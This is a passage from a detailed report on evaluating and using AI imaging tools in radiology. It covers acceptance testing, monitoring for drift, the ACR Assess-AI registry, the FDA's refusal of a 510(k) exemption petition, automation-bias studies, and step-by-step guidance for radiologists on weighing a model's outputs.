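| 200 | 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |

A pass mark doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose a practice tests the model on 50 positive cases and accepts it if it finds at least 43, the smallest number that meets a pass mark of 85%. By chance, a model whose true sensitivity is 90% will fail about one time in eight, and one whose true sensitivity is only 80% will pass about one time in five. Setting the mark beforehand is still worthwhile, because a team that has already seen a result of 84% may decide that 84% is good enough.

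Specificity is easier to measure, since most ordinary scans are negative. If 950 of the 1,000 scans in the table are free of the disease and the model leaves 855 of those unflagged, the interval for specificity is 88% to 92%. The interval for the PPV is 25% to 40%, narrow enough for planning the workload.

A small practice can therefore use a few hundred recent, unselected scans to check that the model runs on its scanners, count the flags per day and see what causes false alarms. It can also catch a gross failure. Among 200 scans without bleeding, RAPID ICH would raise about 11 false alarms at the specificity reported for its clearance and about 52 at the specificity found in Denmark. The Danish hospital could have collected that many scans in about three weeks.

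Even a few positive cases can sometimes show that a tool falls short of published figures. *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm* describes a test in which a commercial tool found 8 of 15 clots on scans ordered to look for them. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is very wide, at 30% to 75%, but it is still entirely below the 90% that most published studies report.

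The same practice cannot learn whether the model's sensitivity is 85% or 92%, whether the model works equally well in men and women, or how it performs on a type of bleed that the practice sees twice a year. To choose between two products, the practice should run both on the same scans, as the Stockholm researchers did. Otherwise a difference in the patients may look like a difference in the software. Small practices could also pool their results, provided they use the same software version and threshold.

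Reviewing every scan takes a lot of radiologists' time, so some hospitals review a selection. At Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, ran a lung-clot tool on scans from 5,042 patients. Two radiologists then independently reviewed 200 cases, made up of every case the tool had flagged and a random selection of the others. This design measures the PPV well but is weaker on missed cases. If a hospital rechecks 100 unflagged scans and finds no disease, about 3% of all its unflagged scans could still show disease, which would be 150 patients among 5,000.

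### Monitoring for drift

An acceptance test measures a model's performance during the months when the practice ran the test. Performance can later change even if the software stays the same, which is called drift. The American College of Radiology lists new hardware, changed scanning protocols, different referral patterns and newly acquired clinics among the reasons to test again, and says every new version of a model needs to be reassessed.

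Confirmed diagnoses arrive slowly, so the first warning of a problem usually has to come from data available sooner. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) proposes comparing the model's inputs and outputs with a baseline from the start of deployment. If they differ too much from that baseline, an alert prompts staff to find out whether the model or the data supply is at fault.

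The flag rate is the simplest output to follow, but it reveals some faults much better than others. At 10% prevalence, the model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity should flag about 180 of every 1,000 scans, though chance alone will vary that number between roughly 155 and 205. If specificity slips to 85%, the expected number rises to 225, and the practice will probably notice within a month. If sensitivity slips to 80%, the expected number falls only to 170, which is within the normal range, even though ten more patients in every 1,000 would go home or wait with an unflagged disease.

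Detecting a loss of sensitivity requires many cases with diagnoses made independently of the model. *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm* (Xi, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared a clot-detection tool's outputs with radiologists' reports for 30,348 scans at two hospitals over three years. Sensitivity was below the published figure of 80%. It was lower in younger patients, in non-Hispanic Black patients and in outpatients at one of the hospitals. The study had 3,565 positive reports, enough to show differences that an acceptance test of 50 positives would miss.

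When monitoring finds a problem, the American College of Radiology suggests notifying the manufacturer, auditing cases to confirm the cause, and going back to the old version or suspending access if patients are at risk. The practice should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model, for the same reason it sets a pass mark.

### Assess-AI and the radiologist's report

Few practices can compare thousands of outputs with diagnoses by hand. The American College of Radiology runs a national registry, Assess-AI, that automates the comparison. A hospital installs the College's software, which removes patients' identities and sends the registry the model's outputs, scan details, basic demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of sites and radiologists, plus $500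 to join the College's registries.

A large language model reads each radiology report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported a haemorrhage. The registry compares that answer with the imaging model's output and shows the hospital how its agreement rate compares with the rates at similar facilities and nationally. Hospitals can look up the disagreements in their own records. The registry covers 12 uses, including haemorrhage, pulmonary embolism and breast density, according to the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026).

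These comparisons can uncover a badly configured model or a sudden change after an upgrade. But an overall agreement rate can mislead, because it mostly reflects the negative scans. If 5% of patients have a disease, software that never flags anything will agree with the reports 95% of the time. Prevalence also differs between hospitals. In Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*, Christoph Wald of the College says that other sites' results are a good guide only when their patients and disease prevalence resemble one's own.

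The College calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that such models can make things up or be overconfident. Even a small error rate can distort the imaging model's measured sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 reports include 50 real haemorrhages, and the language model wrongly labels 1% of the negative reports as positive. That adds nine or ten haemorrhages that don't exist, and the imaging model will be marked as missing most of them. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would then appear to have a sensitivity of 77%.

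Even a perfect reading of the report would not remove the radiologist's own mistakes. In Stockholm, the on-call radiologists missed 24 haemorrhages, and Aidoc's tool flagged 17 of them. If the registry had treated those first reports as the truth, it would have counted all 17 as false alarms, and the tool's calculated PPV would have been closer to 72% than 80%. The second radiologist also missed eight of the 24.

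The radiologist's report isn't independent of the model either, because the radiologist has often seen the output before writing it. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the output arrived before dictation began in 87% of cases. A radiologist reassured by an unflagged scan may miss a clot that the model missed, and the registry will count the case as a success. The sensitivity measured in the study was already disappointing, and the true sensitivity may be lower.

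Agreement can improve while the model stays the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced a tool for detecting clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. Measured against their reports, the tool's PPV would have risen from 70% to 88%. The radiologists may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have started deferring to the software, and it isn't possible to tell which from the agreement rate.

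The American College of Radiology says experts need to review cases where the model and the report disagree. That review corrects errors that only one of them made. To find disease that both missed, a practice also has to have someone who hasn't seen either result reread a random sample of scans that were negative on both. Since such misses are rare, a small sample will often contain none. Later scans, operations and readmissions can also reveal missed diagnoses, and they don't depend on what the first radiologist saw.

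## How wrong outputs sway expert readers

The College's definition rests on the assumption that a clinician who can read a scan unaided will notice when a model's output is wrong. That assumption became part of a regulatory dispute in October 2025, when Harrison.ai, the maker of the stroke tool Annalise Enterprise, asked the FDA to let established manufacturers sell some new imaging AI without premarket review. The company offered trained, qualified users as one of the safeguards.

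### The petition and the FDA's refusal

The petition covered tools for triage, detection, diagnosis, and combined detection and diagnosis. According to the December 2025 Federal Register notice, a manufacturer with one clearance for a triage tool could have skipped the 510(k) for later triage tools. One clearance for any of the other three types would have exempted later tools of all three. In exchange, manufacturers would have had to monitor their products after sale and supply each device only to sites with a training programme for it. Harrison.ai defined the qualified end-user much as the College does.

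The company complained that American radiologists get less capable software than their colleagues abroad. Carey reports the company's argument in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*: manufacturers often seek US clearance for only part of what their products can do.

When the FDA considers such an exemption, it asks whether users would readily detect a change affecting the device's safety before the change harmed anyone. If they would not, the change must not materially raise the risk of injury or misdiagnosis. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists readily detect such changes, either from the images or through routine testing.

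The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption for radiology AI on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that the truth about a patient may not be known until the output has already led to a misdiagnosis. Its example was a screening mammogram. A radiologist who doubts a model's mark often needs a biopsy to find out whether it is a false alarm, so the check puts the patient through the same procedure that a false alarm would.

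This objection applies even to an excellent reader, and it limits what the College can mean by assessing the "validity" of an output. A radiologist can judge whether a mark corresponds to something visible and whether that finding looks suspicious, but often cannot know whether the output is correct.

Harrison.ai's claim was about changes in a device. These are harder to detect than a single wrong output because someone has to notice a pattern across many patients. In the Scottish breast-screening service, a scanner upgrade sharply raised a model's recall rate without worsening the human readers' performance. Even radiologists who spot an error may not tell anyone. The American College of Radiology told the FDA that radiologists rarely interrupt their work to report a disagreement to MAUDE, the agency's database of device problems. Instead, they put their own conclusion in the imaging report.

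Most of the 48 public comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) warned that imaging AI can fail without any visible malfunction, for example by missing a finding or putting a patient in the wrong place in the queue. The FDA reported that over several years it had put every submission under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those manufacturers already had clearance for similar software. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai concluded instead from these holds that the FDA's expectations need another look.

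The American College of Radiology set out conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, without endorsing or flatly opposing it. It strongly supported the qualified-user rule and asked the FDA to specify what an adequate training programme contains and who checks that it works. Manufacturers of detection and diagnosis tools currently have to show that readers perform better with the software. The College suggested that if every user must be able to read the images independently, the relevance of these reader-improvement studies "may diminish", and the FDA could rely on the model's standalone accuracy instead. Harrison.ai later promoted a similar idea, arguing that clinicians routinely verify what AI recommends.

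Both proposals depend on experts correcting a model's errors, and researchers have tested whether they do.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The concern that wrong outputs sway expert readers predates current AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

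In the best-known recent experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

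| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. The table probably exaggerates the effect of the advice because it compares different mammograms. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) reports that three researchers at Brown University pointed out in a letter that the radiologists never read the same cases without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, some of the errors would have happened without the advice.

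It is also unclear how much the AI label mattered. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

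AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues (2026) in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and then with AI at least a month later. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. When they saw the AI's advice first, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). The rate was 41.7% in the least experienced pair and 30.0% in the most experienced, a difference of only seven readings out of 60.

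Letting the radiologists form their own opinion first made little difference in this study. They still changed a correct first answer to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of readings. Adding heatmaps roughly halved that rate.

These two experiments suggest that experience reduces the influence of wrong advice but does not eliminate it. The size of the reduction can only be guessed at, because each of Pesapane's groups had two radiologists.

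### Whether experience predicts who benefits

The largest experiment used a real model and planted no errors in its output. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without the model's estimates. The radiologists resembled qualified end-users in that they had received training on the model and seen examples of its predictions, although the training was brief.

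The researchers measured each answer's error in points on a scale from 0 to 100, so a radiologist who said 70 when the reference probability was 90 had an error of 20. When the model's own error was below 20 points, showing its estimate reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When the model was wrong by more than 80 points, which should be the easiest kind of error to notice, showing its estimate increased the radiologists' error by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 24.3). Such large mistakes were rare, with 371 readings in that group and 176,130 in the most accurate one.

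Some radiologists improved with the model and others got worse. Years in practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools didn't predict who would improve, and unaided accuracy didn't predict it reliably.

That last result depends on measuring readers' skill and improvement on separate cases. Using the same cases for both can make weak readers appear to benefit most, because of regression to the mean. Yu and colleagues found that pattern when they used the same cases, but it was no longer significant when they used separate ones.

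The radiologists who were more accurate alone generally remained more accurate with the model, so the College has good reason to require independent interpretation. But it cannot assume that a good reader will get better with the software. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to AI directly before deciding whether to provide it.

Their results are compatible with the experience gradient in the mammography studies, because they measured who benefited overall, which combines the effects of right and wrong predictions. Dratsch and Pesapane isolated the effect of wrong advice.

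### Accepting a false flag

Automation bias can lead a reader to accept a false flag (an error of commission) or to miss something because the model missed it (an error of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers had already found both kinds of error with older automated systems in settings such as aviation. Experience seems to protect much better against errors of commission than against errors of omission.

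In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. Each radiologist read every scan with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. The software made at least one false mark on half the scans.

The three residents, all with a year or less of neuroradiology, were easily swayed. They rated the falsely marked vessel as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven with the mark on the screen. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software, compared with nine without it. The three very experienced neuroradiologists rated the vessel as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

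The software helped the residents find more aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. A department might accept some extra MRI scans to find every aneurysm, particularly if a senior colleague checks the residents' reports.

The specialists may have resisted the false marks because they recognised the structures underneath, which were vessel loops, small branches and harmless widenings at the origin of a branch. Neuroradiologists see these all the time. In the Stockholm comparison of haemorrhage tools, Järlevi and colleagues also say that the false alarms were often easy for a human reader to dismiss. The radiologists in Pesapane's study had a harder task, because a BI-RADS category that is wrong by one step may be hard to rule out from the image.

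Radiologists may find it hard to reject a flag even when they recognise that it is false. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to recommend follow-up for a marked vessel because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

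In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast imaging residents also sometimes judged a case correctly but acted on a wrong AI risk estimate. When they gave the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. A test that asked only for the category would have counted these cases as ones in which the AI had not swayed the residents.

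Newer systems can also produce arguments for their answers. In AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Song and colleagues report on ten readers who assessed 100 chest cases with advice from large language models. The researchers concluded that expertise may protect against persuasive but incorrect reasoning.

### Missing what the model missed

A false positive at least gives the radiologist something to examine. When a model misses an abnormality, nothing on the screen prompts a second look, so the radiologist has to find it through their own full search.

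Taib, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how incorrect AI output affects ten mammography readers, as AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers first interpreted the cases without the software. Six weeks later, they read them again with commercial AI software while cameras tracked their eyes. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed.

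For those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it, so a typical reader found about ten alone but only five or six with the software on. The readers had considerable experience of mammography but had used AI very little, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

The result for false marks was the opposite. On the 14 cases where the software made one, readers' median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI, meaning they raised fewer false alarms. On one normal mammogram, six of ten readers wrongly marked something unaided but only two did with AI, even though the software had marked three places. It had scored those places 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the readers may have taken such low scores as reassurance.

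Both changes could also have occurred because the AI reading always came second. Readers who had become less willing to recall anyone by then would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking data give some support to the researchers' account, because gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. The researchers' abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports that readers fixated 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47 on the missed cancers, and that their average fixation on the false marks shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

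A 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers by itself. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. If so, telling radiologists to search the whole image would solve only part of the problem.

The software helps partly by changing where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This works well as long as the cancer is in an area the software has marked.

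A radiologist can reasonably be less suspicious of a scan that the model doesn't flag. With 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and 10% prevalence, only 1.2% of unflagged patients have the disease. But if the radiologist also searches less, they are more likely to miss the disease in those patients, whom their own search was supposed to catch.

*MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper on clinical decision support, predicts that this problem grows as clinicians trust a system more, because they then draw a stronger conclusion from the absence of an alert. Many readers in the aneurysm study trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not include scans with only missed aneurysms, so their specialists' resistance to false marks does not show how they would have handled a miss.

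The evidence on omissions is mixed. In the chest X-ray experiment, predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high by the same amount, and they often helped. An underestimate can help when the radiologist's own estimate is too high. For example, if the reference probability is 30%, the radiologist's unaided estimate is 60% and the model's is 10%, moving towards the model improves the radiologist's estimate. A missed cancer is a more extreme underestimate. The most extreme underestimates in Yu's data did harm on average, but the interval included a benefit.

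### Ignoring a correct output

A radiologist who ignored the model would avoid automation bias completely, but would also miss some diagnoses that the model had made correctly. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls the tendency to reject such diagnoses algorithmic aversion.

In the Stockholm study, Aidoc's tool flagged 17 haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed. A reader who overrode every flag that contradicted their first impression would have left all 17 patients undiagnosed. A reader who accepted every flag would have found those haemorrhages, but would also have reported bleeding in 39 patients who had none. Using the tool well means rechecking the scan after an unexpected flag and being willing to change one's mind.

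Radiologists don't always accept a correct suggestion. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, readers at every level of experience chose the wrong category in roughly 18% to 20% of cases where the suggestion on the screen was right. Some of these errors were probably close calls between neighbouring categories, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish aversion to AI advice from honest disagreement with it.

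Override rate alone is a poor measure of skill. A radiologist who overrides 20% of outputs might be correcting the model's errors or introducing new ones, and a hospital has to know the correct diagnoses to tell which.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study whose participants included students, measured how correct and incorrect AI feedback affected the same people. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. On those averages, the software would have to be wrong in nearly three quarters of cases to lower participants' overall accuracy. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points).

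Counting every error equally makes the software look better than it is, because a missed haemorrhage usually matters more than an unnecessary second look. But the figures show why it would be a mistake to train users simply to distrust a model.

### What the laboratory changes

These experiments contain far more disease and wrong outputs than ordinary work. Half of Pesapane's mammograms showed cancer. The AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases in Pesapane's and Dratsch's studies, and in 28 of the 60 cases in Taib's. The rates at which readers followed wrong advice therefore cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in a hospital.

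The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Readers who see frequent mistakes may become suspicious of the software, so an experiment with many errors could understate how much they would trust a system that is nearly always right. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that a high proportion of cancers can also change how readily readers recall a patient. Almost every woman in a screening clinic is healthy, so an unmarked mammogram does not stand out there.

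A missed cancer in a reader study harms nobody, so radiologists might take more care with a real patient. They might also take less when they are tired and have 60 more scans to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that affect automation bias. Real cases may also come with earlier images, a clinical history and a colleague to ask, all of which can expose an error.

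When a reader follows a wrong output, that does not prove the output caused the mistake. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality. But their unaided performance was weak (AUC 0.69), so they would have missed some of those abnormalities anyway. With AI, their AUC rose to 0.90.

In real practice, a reader rarely meets the dangerous case, where the model misses a disease, and no short experiment can reproduce that rarity. Suppose five in every 1,000 screened women have cancer and a model misses a tenth of those cancers. A radiologist who reads the American minimum of 960 mammograms in two years will see a cancer that the model missed about once every four years. They are unlikely to learn from experience how to catch these cancers, and their yearly audit won't show whether they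 can.

### Whether qualified users make reader studies unnecessary

A practical argument for the College's suggestion is that a manufacturer that has to show better reading among specialists may need a very large study, even if its model is accurate. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI raised junior residents' sensitivity from 56.9% to 61.6% and senior residents' from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants' sensitivity went from 68.5% to 70.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

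Standalone accuracy does not measure how well a specialist performs with the model. Two models could have the same sensitivity, each finding 90 of 100 cancers, but miss different ones. Suppose the first misses ten that almost any radiologist would see, and the second misses ten that hardly any would. If radiologists search less carefully when using either model, the first will do more harm, because they may miss the ten cancers they would otherwise have found.

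Taib's figures give a rough sense of scale. If a model misses ten of 100 cancers, and radiologists would find about seven of those ten working alone but only four with the software on, they miss three more cancers because of it. For patients as a group to be no worse off, the software must help radiologists find at least three more of the other 90. It may well help them find many more, but only a study with readers can establish that.

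The qualified-user rule is more convincing as protection against false flags than against missed findings. The neuroradiologists' experience made a clear difference with false flags, but the readers who lost so much sensitivity in Taib's study were already experienced. The FDA's refusal leaves the reader-study requirement in place for detection and diagnosis tools. Triage tools have never had to meet it, although an unflagged scan carries the same risk of falsely reassuring the reader.

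In existing reader studies, an average improvement can hide serious harm in the few cases the model got wrong. The manufacturer already knows which cases those were, so it could report readers' accuracy on them, with and without the software, with separate figures for false flags and missed findings. A hospital could then see from the public summary whether clinicians like its own had caught the model's mistakes.

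## Judging a single output, step by step

A fixed order of work at the workstation gives a reader a better chance of rejecting a model's wrong outputs without dismissing its right ones. For a scan that has passed the input check, it runs as follows:

1. Read the images and settle on an answer, including where any finding is and roughly how likely disease is.
2. Open the model's output.
3. Confirm that the output concerns the same finding, in the same place.
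4. Compare the two answers.
5. If they differ, return to the images and look for the reason.
6. Record the final answer and any disagreement.

The third step is easy to skip when the two answers seem to match. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives* (Hall, 2025) describes a comparison of radiologists with commercial software on 3,183 examinations by digital breast tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. Both raised a false alarm in 71 examinations, but they flagged at least one finding in common in only 46 of those. In the other 25, they flagged different findings, and a radiologist who compared only the overall verdicts would have mistaken the software's mark for confirmation.

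The third step is impossible with a triage flag that gives no location, so the radiologist can't use the flag to confirm the particular bright spot they were wondering about.

### Whether to read first or look first

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes three reading orders. With the model as second reader, the radiologist reads the scan and then switches the model on. With the model as concurrent reader, its output is available throughout the reading. With the model as first reader, the radiologist only checks its results. According to the guide, no product was licensed for this last use at the time.

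The most direct comparison of the first two orders comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the model's output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after entering their own answers, which they could then change.

| | Output shown throughout | Own reading first |
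|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the model was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Agreed with the model's flag | 71% | 65% |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

Reading the X-ray first made participants less likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. With so few participants, some of these small differences may be due to chance. The extra 13 seconds could also be due to chance, because participants' average times per X-ray ranged from little more than a minute to more than six.

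Participants who read the images first then revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the model. The model was more accurate (94%) than they were, so they would probably have done better to change their minds more often. Committing to an answer makes readers less likely to take good advice as well as bad, so in the fifth step the reader returns to the images.

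The radiologists in Pesapane's mammography experiment changed their first answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Each X-ray had 33 answers to reconsider, compared with one rating per mammogram, and the veterinary radiologists may not have wanted to reopen a finished case.

Reading the image before consulting the model usually takes longer. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 review of studies on lung nodules, found that readers took longer when they used the model second and saved time when they used it concurrently. In the two studies that compared the orders directly, sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when readers used the model second. The reviewers still considered concurrent reading more feasible, given radiologists' full schedules.

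But concurrent reading doesn't always save time. In the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues, the software cut the average reading time from 179 seconds to 136, and readers at every level of experience became faster. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), by contrast, the junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 seconds to 122 with the software, and the senior's rose from 89 to 103. Two radiologists who read children's whole-body scans for *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) also took longer with the model's overlays.

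The number of marks may explain part of the difference, because a careful reader has to check each mark. In the tomosynthesis study, radiologists and software raised false alarms in the same share of examinations, but the software marked 932 false findings while the radiologists marked 315.

Starting from the model's output can save the most time. Khoobi (2025) compared ordinary structured reports on X-rays with ones that AI had already filled in. With the pre-filled reports, readers finished in an average of 25 seconds instead of 37 and were more accurate. Their eyes also made fewer movements across the X-ray, an average of 97 instead of 123. They may have searched more efficiently or just searched less. Searching less would matter most when the draft had left something out.

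Reading the image before seeing the model's output is the better default for a qualified end-user. The evidence that this order improves accuracy is thin, but only this order gives the clinician an independent answer to compare with the output. Research on combining human and model judgments often uses it for the same reason. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that all followed this order, including one in which 12 radiologists classified 120 knee scans. Before adopting this order, a practice should check that the product's labelling allows it.

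Software can enforce the order without adding much time. Kocak (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, describes systems that compare the radiologist's dictated report with the model's findings and raise an alert only when the two conflict. For most scans, the radiologist never sees the output, so it can't influence the reading. If the model raises many false alarms, though, the radiologist will soon lose patience with the interruptions.

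### The four possible outcomes

| Reader | Model | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Flags the same finding | Report it, then finish searching the rest of the scan |
| No finding | No flag | Report the reader's own result, and don't treat the model's agreement as proof |
| No finding | Flag | Look again at the marked place, on other series and on earlier scans, and decide what is there |
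| Finding | No flag | Check whether the model covers this finding, and keep it unless a second look gives a reason to drop it |

A Swedish screening trial shows how often disease is found depending on which readers, human or AI, flagged the mammogram. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers 54,991 women. Two radiologists and a detection model independently read each woman's mammogram. If any of the three flagged it, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall her for tests.

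| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Model only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the model | 629 | 360 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Model and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 28.3 |

**Both positive.** In the trial, agreement between a radiologist and the model was much stronger evidence of cancer than agreement between two radiologists. The same harmless shadows may mislead two radiologists, while a model tends to make different mistakes. The model may also have read these mammograms more accurately than the radiologists did. But even when both radiologists and the model flagged a mammogram, cancer was found in only 28% of cases. A radiologist therefore still has to decide what the finding is, then search the rest of the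 scan fully, since the model may not have marked a second abnormality.

False alarms shared by radiologists and software also deserve some attention. Of the 46 tomosynthesis examinations in which both wrongly flagged the same finding, 39% led to a biopsy. About 44% of those biopsies found high-risk lesions, which are not cancer but may need treatment or closer follow-up. That is only about eight women, so the figure is very rough.

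**When the reader's and the model's results are both negative**, the patient is usually healthy. This is by far the most common result when a disease is rare. It is less reassuring than two independent checks would be, because reader and model tend to miss the same cases. In the Stockholm comparison of haemorrhage tools, the first radiologist missed 24 of 176 haemorrhages and Aidoc's tool missed 17. If those errors had been unrelated, both would have missed two or three of the same haemorrhages, but both missed seven.

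The two checks are even less independent if the radiologist saw the empty output first. A patient whose symptoms strongly suggest the disease may therefore need a different test, even after two negative readings.

**Model only.** When the model flags a scan that the radiologist called negative, the flag is less likely to be right than the model's overall record suggests, because the obvious cases are already in the "both positive" group. About 80% of Aidoc's flags in Stockholm were correct, but among scans that the first radiologist had called negative, the share may have been as low as 30% (17 real haemorrhages and at most 39 false alarms). Even a 30% chance of haemorrhage easily justifies a second look at a head scan.

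The second look should end with a specific explanation, such as a calcified membrane that looked the same two years ago. "I still don't see it" is weaker, because the radiologist may have missed the same thing twice. If the radiologist finds no explanation and the disease is dangerous, they should ask a colleague, preferably without saying which answer came from the model.

In the Swedish discussions, radiologists were probably too quick to dismiss the model. They recalled one woman in 22 when only the model had flagged her mammogram, and one in seven when only one radiologist had. Yet they found twice as many cancers per 100 mammograms flagged only by the model as per 100 flagged only by one radiologist. These counts leave out cancers in women who were not recalled, and nearly all the women flagged only by the model were in that group. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*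 reports that the researchers planned to look for cancers that appeared later.

Kocak describes another screening programme, which used a model as a safety net after two radiologists had agreed not to recall a woman. If the model flagged her mammogram, an arbitrator reviewed it. With this step, the programme found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with only a few more recalls.

**If only the reader sees a finding**, the radiologist should first check whether the model could have flagged it. When the finding is outside the tool's scope, such as a fracture on a scan analysed for haemorrhage or a brainstem stroke the tool is not cleared to detect, the missing flag is no reason to doubt it. When the finding is within scope, the radiologist should look again for artefacts and normal structures that resemble disease, and then trust the images.

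Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed patients whose radiologists had diagnosed a lung clot on a scan the model did not flag. Of those who had another scan within 30 days, 54% had no clot on it according to both the radiologist and the model. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved the clots before the second scan. Only 3.8% of the whole group had a second scan, and doctors presumably chose them for a reason, so the 54% figure can't be used as an error rate.

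### How far an output should move the reader

Likelihood ratios quantify the comparison. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan and estimates a 5% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 19, and the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.
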